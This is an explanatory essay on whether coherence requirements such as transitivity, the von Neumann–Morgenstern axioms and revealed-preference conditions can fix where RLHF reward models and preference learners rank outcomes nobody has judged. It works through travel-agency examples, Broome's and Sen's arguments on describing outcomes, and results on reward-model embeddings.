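# Can coherence requirements guide learned preferences about unfamiliar outcomes without assuming values?

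## The problem of ranking outcomes nobody has judged

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns to rank outcomes from people's comparisons, such as a choice between two answers or two routes. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a language model to answer users' questions, collect human comparisons and train a second model to predict them, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. People can compare only a small sample of the possible outcomes, but the ranking has to cover the rest too.

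Suppose a travel agency trains such a learner on customers' comparisons of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, for various lengths of stay and at various prices. The agency then starts selling a fortnight in Bangkok at half price, after which the traveller takes a pill and forgets the whole trip. Customers have only compared holidays that people remember, so none of them has said how much remembering a holiday is worth. The forgotten fortnight is a novel outcome, meaning one about which the learner has no direct human judgement, but the learner must still rank it against the other holidays.

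Coherence is an appealing guide here. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam should, it seems, also rank Cardiff above Amsterdam, and we can say so without any opinion about the three cities. A coherence requirement restricts combinations of preferences in this way, without ruling out any single preference on its own. If such requirements could determine where the forgotten fortnight ranks, the agency would have its ranking without anyone having to decide what makes a holiday good. Whether they can depends on what they require.

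### Preferences, utilities and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference. A person weakly prefers B to A if she considers B at least as desirable as A. She strictly prefers B to A if she weakly prefers B to A but not A to B, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. Completeness requires that, of any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers B to A and C to B, she weakly prefers C to A.

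If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is automatic, because a customer with two buttons in front of her will press one. But most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view she may press a button without having made any such judgement. *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT's essay on the use of coherence arguments in AI safety, gives a test. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and a dollar is then added to the egg. If she had been indifferent, the dollar would have settled the choice, so if she is still torn, she has what EJT calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. A customer faced with the forgotten fortnight could easily be in this position.

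If there are finitely many options and the preferences over them are complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number, its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options. For example, two options with utilities 2 and 4 average 3, and two with utilities 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Averages of these numbers therefore can't determine which risky choice is better.

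Decision theorists use lotteries to construct a utility scale with meaningful distances. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which writes out the definition for a computer proof-checker, defines a lottery as an assignment of a nonnegative probability to each outcome, with the probabilities adding up to one. Suppose a customer likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way up her scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so her numbers cannot simply be added to another customer's.

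This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences justify this assumption. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she weakly prefers B to A, she also weakly prefers a lottery between B and some third thing to the same lottery with A in place of B. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if ranking lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes reproduces her ranking. That function is unique except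 for the choice of its zero and unit.

The theorem takes preferences over all the lotteries as given and derives utilities from them. This matters for the travel agency because, if the forgotten fortnight is one of the outcomes, the theorem's premises already include preferences about it.

The theorem also doesn't give anyone a reason to satisfy the four conditions, and independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. She can have 2,400 dollars whichever ticket comes up, or she can take a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the others. Many people take the sure money. If tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same.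 Their choices violate independence, and many of them see nothing wrong with that.

### The money pump

The usual defence of such conditions is that violating them costs money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars; B, an associate professorship at 5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at 6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, each time for the prestige at a small loss of pay, but he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. He starts with A, and the dean charges him 20 dollars for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. He wanted each trade, but he ends up with his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

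A candidate who foresaw that taking B leads to buying A back would stop this by refusing the second trade, since he prefers C to A. Gustafsson concedes the point and rearranges the offers. The candidate can first pay a little to keep A, which ends the dealings. If he declines, he can swap A for B, which also ends them. If he declines that too, he can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, he sees that he would take C at the last offer, so the second is in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying a little to keep A. He prefers to keep A, so he pays, although he could have kept it for free by declining all three offers.

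How much this proves is disputed. EJT points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they rest on assumptions about how an agent chooses over time, and that Gustafsson's own pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Even if a rational person must satisfy a condition, an artificial agent may not. For ranking new outcomes, it is enough to note that the pump counts against the candidate's cycle as a whole. He could escape by reversing any of the three preferences, and the argument does not favour one reversal over another.

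### How a reward model gets its scores

In RLHF the ranking sits in a reward model, a model trained on human or machine comparisons to give each response or outcome a score. The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. To train the network, the developers compute the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice for each pair in the data, take its negative logarithm as a penalty, and adjust the network to lower the average penalty. With a gap of 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the judge chose the higher-scoring option and about 1.31 when she chose the other. *From Approximation to Emergence*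 (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, because adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities.

The score also differs from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility because its gaps measure how reliably people choose, whereas gaps in utility measure what odds they would accept. Almost everybody prefers eleven dollars to ten, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices will put a wide gap between them. Hardly anybody would run a serious risk for the extra dollar, so the gap in utility is tiny. Lambert notes that the theorem is supposed to justify scalar rewards, then lists ways this justification fails in practice: the way a screen displays the choices influences people's preferences, and preferences may shift while someone labels many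 examples in a row.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. The reward model's ranking is complete and transitive regardless of the labels, because its scores are real numbers. Any two real numbers can be compared, and their order has no cycles.

A reward model also scores any outcome described to it. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model, so the reward model inherits that model's understanding of words. The agency's model will therefore score a description of the forgotten fortnight just as it scores Cardiff. The score can be poor even when the input has changed far less. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*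 (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on prompts and responses like those it was trained on, and 65.69% accurate after the experimenters replaced certain words in the responses with random ones. They could measure that drop because they still had labels to check against, but no labels exist for a feature that no judge has weighed.

"The preferences are coherent" can be a claim about the people or about the learner, and one can easily be true without the other. Suppose one customer ranks Amsterdam over Bangkok over Cardiff, a second ranks Bangkok over Cardiff over Amsterdam, and a third ranks Cardiff over Amsterdam over Bangkok. Each customer's preferences are transitive, but their pooled comparisons form a cycle, since two out of three prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two out of three prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two out of three prefer Cardiff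 to Amsterdam. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these nine comparisons gives the cities equal scores, which are coherent but match none of the customers' opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developers sampled the pairs and which loss they minimised. A money pump can exploit a person whose preferences are cyclic, but this is no evidence that a learner which removes the cycle represents that person's preferences correctly.

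### Three kinds of novelty

New outcomes are not all new in the same way, and the difference affects how much old judgements can contribute.

The mildest kind of unfamiliar outcome is a familiar option at new odds or a new price. The customer from the earlier example, for instance, has never considered a lottery with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Her utilities for the two cities are 1 and 0, so the lottery's expected utility is 0.5, below Bangkok's 0.75. If she satisfies the four conditions, she is already committed to preferring Bangkok to the lottery.

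A second kind of unfamiliar outcome combines familiar features in a way nobody has judged. Customers may have compared train journeys with flights, winter trips with summer ones, and Bangkok with Cardiff, without anyone having considered a winter journey to Bangkok by train. Those comparisons provide evidence about each feature, but they don't establish whether the features' values add up or whether one feature makes another less appealing.

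The forgotten fortnight is of the third kind because it has a feature that no judge has ever weighed. But the classification depends on how the agency records the product. If its database has fields for destination, length and price but none for memory, the forgotten fortnight is recorded as two weeks in Bangkok at a new price, which is of the mildest kind.

### What a method might presuppose

The missing field is relevant to what it means to rank new outcomes "without assuming values". A value premise is a claim, not implied by coherence, about what is better or about which differences between outcomes matter. These two kinds of claim are quite different.

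A method might assume a verdict on the novel outcome itself, for example that forgotten holidays are worse than remembered ones, or worth half as much. Such an assumption is easy to spot, and a designer who wants to stay neutral will leave it out.

A method that avoids the first presupposition may still presuppose a view of which differences between outcomes count. Deciding when two descriptions stand for the same outcome is called individuation. A database without a memory field treats outcomes that differ only in memory as the same, though nobody wrote down an opinion about memory. A designer probably cannot avoid making such decisions. If she treats every difference in circumstances as a difference in outcome, the candidate with the three contracts can say that contract A after three swaps is a different outcome from contract A at the start, and his cycle disappears. AI Impacts' *What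 do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. Gustafsson's remedy is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, but this rule needs a prior view of what one may rationally care about. The philosopher John Broome has made a related argument about how to describe options.

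### The question

Given a set of human comparisons, a rule for when two outcomes count as the same, and a list of coherence requirements, a coherent extension is a ranking that keeps all the comparisons, adds the novel outcome and satisfies the requirements. Do all coherent extensions put the novel outcome in the same place? The existing comparisons narrow down its place more in some cases than in others. Where several places remain possible, what selects one, and is that a value premise in either sense?

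The answer determines what a customer who dislikes the ranking should object to. If every coherent extension puts the forgotten fortnight below Cardiff, she has to withdraw one of her own judgements, or dispute a requirement or the way the outcomes were described. If the extensions differ on this, something else fixed the position, perhaps a field that a database designer left out or an association in the language model's training text, and the customers had no say in it.

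In RLHF, a misranked outcome also does more harm than its rarity in the data suggests. The last training step pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best and warns that this step is prone to over-optimisation. If the reward model happens to overrate an outcome that no judge has seen, the language model can drift towards it, with no comparison in the data to correct the error. In the agency example, the equivalent would be a system that recommends the forgotten fortnight to everyone.

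## Describing the outcomes: which differences may count

A customer's opinion of Bangkok is relevant to the forgotten fortnight only if that fortnight counts as a holiday in Bangkok. The agency therefore has to decide which differences make two holidays different outcomes before it can apply any coherence requirement. The philosopher John Broome argued in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that coherence cannot settle which differences count.

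### Broome's argument

Broome starts from David Hume's view that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Broome calls someone who goes no further than this an extreme Humean. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, such as cycles. She can rely only on coherence requirements and a rule about matching means to ends. A learner that is meant to rank outcomes without assuming values is in the same position.

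Broome's example is a traveller called Maurice, who chooses between two options at a time. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he prefers home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. He doesn't think choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, because he sees that choice as cultured. These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each.

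The usual repair is to describe the options more finely. Staying at home becomes two outcomes, one in which Maurice is a coward and one in which he isn't. With ≻ for "ranks above", his preferences are now:

$$\text{home, not a coward} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, a coward}$$

The outcome at the top is no longer the outcome at the bottom, so there is no cycle.

The problem is that this repair can make anyone's cyclic preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. These preferences look plainly irrational. But if buying Fiat when Renault is on offer and buying Fiat when Volkswagen is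 on offer count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

Suppose we treat an option as a different outcome depending on the alternative it is offered against. Three options offered in pairs then give six outcomes, each of which appears in only one possible choice. Transitivity applies only where two comparisons share an outcome, and here none do, so no set of choices could violate it. It would also be useless for ranking anything new. If Bangkok-instead-of-Cardiff and Bangkok-instead-of-Amsterdam are different outcomes, and a customer ranks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam, the agency can't infer how the customer would rank Cardiff and Amsterdam.

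So there has to be a limit on splitting outcomes, and Broome gives it in two forms. We can count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we can allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. He regards these as the same condition, since under either one Herb may not care which other shares were on offer.

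This condition is a value premise because it rules out a single preference. Under it, Herb may not prefer Fiat-beside-Renault to Fiat-beside-Volkswagen, whatever else he prefers. A moderate Humean cannot accept the condition, but without it, transitivity leaves people free to choose in any pattern they like. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to become an extreme Humean or give up being a Humean.

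Broome's limit is hard to apply. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes it to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are one outcome. Filipović reads Broome as allowing the split, provided that staying at home really would be cowardly. Filipović then changes the story so that Maurice would stay at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. If feeling silly is enough to separate two outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. If it isn't enough, Maurice can fairly ask why he should give up the option he values more. These cases make the limit look arbitrary in places, but they don't show how to do without one.

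### The last apple

Amartya Sen made a parallel argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), starting from choices instead of preferences. At a dinner, someone can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate a standard consistency condition, which says that a person who picks an option from a larger set should also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Mamou tells a related story from Sen that produces a cycle. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples he politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for his host.

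Both guests choose consistently once we describe the options as "the last apple" or "the apple my host would have liked", but we can write those descriptions only because we know about table manners. Sen concluded that nobody can find a set of choices inconsistent without knowing what the chooser was trying to do.

Broome asks which preferences a rational person may have, while Sen asks what an observer can conclude from behaviour. A preference learner is in the observer's position, because its data show which of two options the judge clicked but not why.

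One might answer that manners are a fact about the guest and don't affect the apple's value. Philosophers disagree about whether an option's value is independent of the alternatives. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, asks whether the value of a fine meal depends only on the tastes and experiences it provides, or also on which other meals were available. Larry Temkin has argued that if the alternatives affect value, "better than" isn't transitive, but Handfield denies that this follows.

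### Independence and the price of nothing

Other requirements besides transitivity have this problem. Filipović notes that Broome raised it for independence and James Dreier for continuity. Allais's tickets illustrate the problem for independence. Many people take the sure 2,400 dollars but switch to the gamble when tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option.

Suppose nothing has utility 0, 2,500 dollars has utility 1 and 2,400 dollars has utility 0.96. When those 66 tickets are blank, the gamble pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets and is worth 0.33, while the safer option pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and is worth 0.34 × 0.96, or about 0.326. In the original choice, the gamble is worth 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.96, or about 0.964, while the sure money is worth 0.96. The gamble is better in both cases. No other utilities for the three sums would make it better in one case and worse in the other,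 because the 66 tickets always add the same amount to both sides.

We can split "nothing" into two outcomes. Drawing ticket 1, which pays nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars is painful, and may be a worse outcome than merely winning nothing. If its utility is −0.5, the gamble in the original choice has an expected utility of about 0.959, slightly less than that of the sure money. The switch then makes sense, as it would for any utility below −0.36.

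But this works only for one kind of regret. On ticket 1 the safer option pays 2,400 dollars in both versions of the choice, so a person who regrets every missed 2,400 dollars will feel the same regret in both. If that regret has a utility of −0.5 each time, she should take the safer option both times. Only someone who minds giving up a *certainty* has a reason to switch. Before we can call the switch a violation, we need to know whether an outcome may include the first regret, the second or neither, and independence doesn't settle this.

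### Why a money pump cannot choose the description

A money pump doesn't show which description is correct, although losing money seems a more objective test. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and goes. He ends up with the trip he started with and less money, even though his preferences were transitive on the finer description throughout.

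Broome replies that this is sharp practice. By offering the mountains, the trader turned a harmless stay at home into a cowardly one, much as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. No rational preferences could protect Maurice from such a trader. Filipović answers that the trader hides nothing and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, so if transitive preferences don't protect people against him, the money pump gives them no reason to have such preferences.

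Both replies assume that the pump counts against Maurice's preferences only if "home" stays the same outcome from one offer to the next. A money-pump argument depends on a fixed description of the outcomes but can't establish one. The practical threat may also be small. Filipović cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), who reviewed over a hundred studies of such violations and found no evidence that anyone was exploiting the people who committed them.

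### Letting the agent's own concerns decide

Several philosophers have tried to find a limit on splitting in the agent's own concerns, which would avoid telling anybody what to care about.

Dreier's (1996) proposal uses preferences that nobody can act on. For the redescribed ranking to be transitive, Maurice has to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is an option. But he can imagine it, and Dreier holds that his preferences are rational only if he would choose home. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, because a person might not choose home in the imagined case.

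Filipović points out that Herb would pass it. Herb likes Fiat when it appears beside Renault, so he presumably also prefers that version of Fiat to Volkswagen. Mamou objects that people who seem reasonable can fail the test. His example is Mauricette, a traveller who has Maurice's three preferences for other reasons: she prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but she is homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. In her case, Rome is the outcome that needs splitting, and she has no reason to prefer any version of home to skiing.

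Dreier could extend his test to all the imaginary comparisons, as Mamou admits, but there would be very many. Ten options offered in pairs give 90 combinations of an option with a rival. These combinations form 4,005 pairs, and a person could actually face only 45 of them. A learner could ask people hypothetical questions about some of the others, and the answers might be valuable, but they would be new human judgements, which the learner needs because coherence hasn't provided them.

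According to Mamou, Philip Pettit holds that people want prospects because of their properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight because of the film, but also doesn't want to, because it would disappoint his mother. To know when two outcomes are the same, we have to know which properties move him, and Pettit relies on our everyday understanding of people for this. That seems sensible, and it suits a learner that describes outcomes by their features. But Pettit himself infers that decision theory cannot stand on its own, so he in effect concedes Broome's point about whether coherence is enough.

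Mamou replies that Broome expects too much of decision theory. When textbook writers describe bets on the colour of a ball, they assume that the person betting cares only about the money. If she also liked red, the description would have to include that. According to Mamou, every decision problem assumes that its description contains whatever matters to the agent. Maurice can claim that the description with three outcomes is complete or that the one with four is, but not both, and he is irrational only if he claims the first. Mamou thinks that deciding which description is right requires a separate theory of representation, which somebody should develop.

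He uses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman to show why the two questions should be kept separate. A disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but they prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to 400 certain deaths. Both cases offer the same options if only the numbers of people who live and die matter. To call the subjects inconsistent, we have to assume that only those numbers matter to *them*.

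Filipović's objection to Mamou seems to me decisive for a learner. The agent's concerns determine both which outcomes there are and how the agent ranks them, so it is unsurprising that the ranking is coherent. Herb passes the coherence test again because it matters to him which shares are on offer. A theory of representation could exclude Herb's description, but the exclusion would then come from that theory rather than from coherence, and the theory would need a standard for which concerns are good enough.

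Mamou may well have rescued decision theory, but the travel agency has to write the description too. Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou also discusses, shows how little help the existing judgements give. In this version the desirability of an outcome is an average over the finer outcomes it contains, weighted by their probabilities. For a fortnight in Bangkok:

$$D(\text{Bangkok}) = D(\text{remembered})\,P(\text{remembered}) + D(\text{forgotten})\,P(\text{forgotten})$$

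Here D is desirability, and both probabilities assume that the customer goes to Bangkok. The formula keeps coarse and fine descriptions in agreement, but the choice between them still matters. Customers who put Bangkok at 0.75 assumed they would remember the trip. That gives remembering a probability of 1 and forgetting a probability of 0, so the equation holds whatever value we give to the forgotten fortnight.

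Filipović prefers to individuate outcomes as things a person can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then the same outcome whatever else is on offer, and he accepts that Maurice's cycle is sometimes rational. On this rule, the forgotten fortnight is a separate outcome because the pill comes with the package whatever else the agency sells. But a fortnight with a blue ticket wallet is also a separate outcome, and the rule doesn't determine which of these differences makes a holiday worse. The rule also leaves Maurice's cowardice out of the outcomes, and a learner would need to include it to produce a ranking without cycles that still respects his reasons.

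### Can the learner find the differences in the data?

Perhaps the learner can find out which differences may count without a designer listing them. It could begin with every detail in its records and keep the distinctions that help it predict comparisons it hasn't trained on. If customers regularly choose hotels with a pool over otherwise similar hotels, it will learn to distinguish hotels with pools from those without.

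This works for details that vary in the data, but it assumes that whatever influences people's choices should count. Lambert's remark that screen layout affects preferences shows the problem. If judges tend to click on the answer on the left, an answer's position helps to predict their choices, so the learner would treat the same answer on the left and on the right as two outcomes. Developers would rightly want to remove this effect, but not in order to predict choices better.

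The data also can't distinguish Maurice from Herb. Each of them produces three clicks that form a cycle, and so does someone whose finger slipped. More data would rule out the slip, because people rarely slip the same way every time, but it would not show that cowardice is a better reason than a dislike of buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is available.

A new feature is the hardest case because it doesn't vary in the data. The records contain no forgotten holidays, so distinguishing them from remembered ones doesn't improve the learner's predictions. A learner that prefers simple descriptions will merge the two and value them equally, which attributes to the customers an indifference that none of them expressed. If the learner keeps them apart, it still has no evidence about which is better. A designer can choose either default, but she can't justify the choice from the data.

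### What a reward model can tell apart

A modern reward model uses a language model, rather than a written list of outcomes, to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small final component then turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score, whatever the judges think of them. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work out what this means when the judges disagree.

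They assume that each judge has a utility for every response and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that each judge is coherent apart from random noise. The model learns from the average of the judges' probabilities, written p̄, and as with the three customers who disagreed about the cities, these averages can form a cycle. The excess loss of a reward model is how much worse it predicts than a predictor that knows p̄ exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that it has two parts:

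$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, F(\Delta r))\right]$$

Here p̃ is the average of p̄ over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart, and F(Δr) is the probability implied by the model's scores. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability approximates another, and it is zero when they are equal. The first part, the *embedding loss*, comes from distinctions that the embedding discards. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from the gap between the preferences that remain after averaging and the scores. If those preferences contain a cycle, no scores can close the gap.

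Their smallest example has three responses. The judges prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time with probability 2/3. An embedding that merges the first and third has to give them even odds, although the judges prefer the third. If the embedding separates all three, the scores would have to drop by log 2, about 0.69, at each step around the cycle, or 2.08 in total. But score differences around a cycle always sum to zero, so no scores fit.

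If we draw pairs at random, allowing repeats, the formula gives a lowest possible excess loss of about 0.038 with these numbers for either embedding. All of this is embedding loss when the embedding merges the two responses, and agreement cost when it separates them. The coarse embedding hides the disagreement without fitting the judges any better.

For the general case, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss. They consider a series of embeddings in which each one keeps all the distinctions of the one before and may add more. One part of the bound, the error from lost distinctions, never rises along the series. The other part depends on how often three randomly drawn responses form a clear cycle, for instance one in which every majority is at least 60 to 40. They prove only that a lower bound on the frequency of such cycles never falls along the series, and the frequency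 itself may fall.

They tested the idea on artificial data and on human ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the embeddings gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that the best number depends on the dataset.

I would be careful with that last result. An embedding that keeps all the old distinctions can reproduce every set of scores that the coarser one allowed, so refining the embedding can't raise the lowest possible excess loss if the score function is unrestricted and the fitting is perfect. A minimum in the middle must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or embeddings that don't quite preserve the earlier distinctions. The experiments are good evidence that finer embeddings expose more conflict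 between judges, but weaker evidence that a coarser embedding represents the judges better.

Training is also not guaranteed to find a good compromise by itself. Dong and colleagues studied a process that repeatedly refits the model and then shifts the data towards high-scoring responses. They show that neither the embedding error nor the number of cycles has to fall, and that the process can settle only when every response in the data gets the same score. In their simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss went up.

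In Maurice's case, by contrast, a finer description *removed* a cycle, because Broome splits one option according to its rival. A reward model's score for a response does not depend on the rival, so a finer embedding can only separate one response from another. A model whose scores did depend on the rival could match any table of pairwise probabilities exactly, because the gap between the two scores could be set separately for each pair. For the same reason, its scores for known pairs would imply nothing about a new pair. This is the empty transitivity that Broome warned about. Developers avoid it by assuming that the rival makes no difference to how good a response is, which is itself a limit on splitting.

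The forgotten fortnight depends instead on whether the embedding registers the sentence about the pill. If it doesn't, the reward model gives the forgotten and remembered fortnights the same score. If it does, the scores can differ, but the excess loss doesn't indicate how far apart they should be or which should be higher, because it is an average over the holidays in the data, all of which customers remember.

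## Working out what existing judgements already settle

Suppose the agency adds a memory field to its database, so that the forgotten fortnight counts as a separate outcome. It can then work out what its customers' judgements already imply about that outcome. In principle, it can do this by considering every coherent extension of the judgements and finding what holds in all of them.

We can do this by hand when transitivity and completeness are the only requirements. Suppose a customer ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok and Bangkok above Cardiff. The forgotten fortnight (N) can then go in seven places without making her ranking incoherent: above all three cities, below all three, in either of the two gaps, or level with any one of them. If she then says she prefers Bangkok to N, three places remain: between Bangkok and Cardiff, level with Cardiff, or below Cardiff. All three put Amsterdam above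 N, although she never compared the two.

Transitivity only links judgements into chains like this one. If no chain leads from one outcome to another in either direction, we can rank either above the other without creating a cycle, so the extensions differ on which ranks higher. This applies to any outcome that appears in no judgement, because it isn't part of any chain.

### A place on the utility scale

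The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require much more than transitivity, so they might settle more. Suppose the same customer is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 0, Bangkok's utility is 0.6. What utility can N have?

N can have any utility. If we give N any utility u, keep the three old utilities, and rank all lotteries over the four outcomes by expected utility, the resulting preferences satisfy all four conditions and match her old preferences on every lottery that doesn't involve N. This works for u = 0.3 and also for u = −50. With u = −50, she would rather go to Cardiff for certain than take a lottery with a 98% chance of Amsterdam and a 2% chance of the forgotten fortnight. That aversion is extreme, but it violates none of the conditions.

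Without a judgement about N, coherence settles only the comparisons in which the value of N cancels out. A lottery with a 30% chance of N and a 70% chance of Amsterdam beats one with a 30% chance of N and a 70% chance of Bangkok, because N adds 0.3u to the expected utility of both. But if two lotteries give N different chances, the gap between their expected utilities rises or falls steadily with u, so it is positive for some values of u and negative for others.

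Now suppose the customer makes two judgements. She prefers N to an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.5, and she prefers Bangkok to N. This leaves

$$0.5 < u < 0.6$$

Every number in this interval still gives a coherent extension, but the extensions now agree on much more. Where a gamble below names only a chance of Amsterdam, the other outcome is Cardiff. N is better than a 45% chance of Amsterdam and worse than a two-in-three chance. An even chance of N or Amsterdam is worth between 0.75 and 0.8, so it beats a 70% chance of Amsterdam but may or may not beat a 77% chance. N beats a 55% chance of Amsterdam if u is 0.58 but not if u is 0.52, so that comparison also remains open.

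We can test any comparison across the infinitely many extensions by calculating the gap in expected utility at just u = 0.5 and u = 0.6. If the gap is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere in between, and if it changes sign, the comparison is open. With several new outcomes, each judgement becomes a linear inequality in their unknown utilities. We can then find the smallest and largest possible gap by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a linear formula under linear constraints.

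The customer's two answers have settled an unlimited number of further comparisons. But both answers were about the forgotten fortnight, so it is no longer a novel outcome. Coherence only extended her opinion of N to other comparisons. That extension also relied on independence, and a customer who chooses as many people do in Allais's example would have no reason to accept the results.

### What purchases reveal

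A purchase can be more informative than a comparison between two options, because the buyer passes over everything else she could have afforded. Economists have worked out in detail what we can infer from such choices.

Suppose a holidaymaker pays for water sports in tokens. Last year kayaking cost 1 token an hour and diving cost 2. She had 10 tokens and bought 4 hours of kayaking and 3 of diving, a bundle we can write as (4, 3). This year kayaking costs 2 tokens and diving costs 1, and she has 12 tokens. What might she buy if her preferences haven't changed?

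She shouldn't buy (5, 2). Last year she chose (4, 3), although (5, 2) would have cost 9 tokens and left her one to spare. This year (4, 3) would cost 11 tokens and also leave her one to spare. If she bought (5, 2) instead, her two purchases would imply that she prefers each bundle to the other.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any bundle that cost no more at the time. If purchases reveal a preference for bundle A over bundle B, directly or through a chain of such preferences, GARP requires that the buyer never choose B when A is strictly cheaper.

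If she spends all 12 tokens this year and buys x hours of kayaking, she can afford 12 − 2x hours of diving. At last year's prices, the bundle would have cost

$$x + 2(12 - 2x) = 24 - 3x$$

which is 10 tokens or less whenever x is at least 14/3. GARP therefore excludes buying 4 hours and 40 minutes of kayaking or more. Since she could buy at most 6 hours, this removes about 22% of her new budget line, the set of bundles that use up all her tokens. It permits the other 78%.

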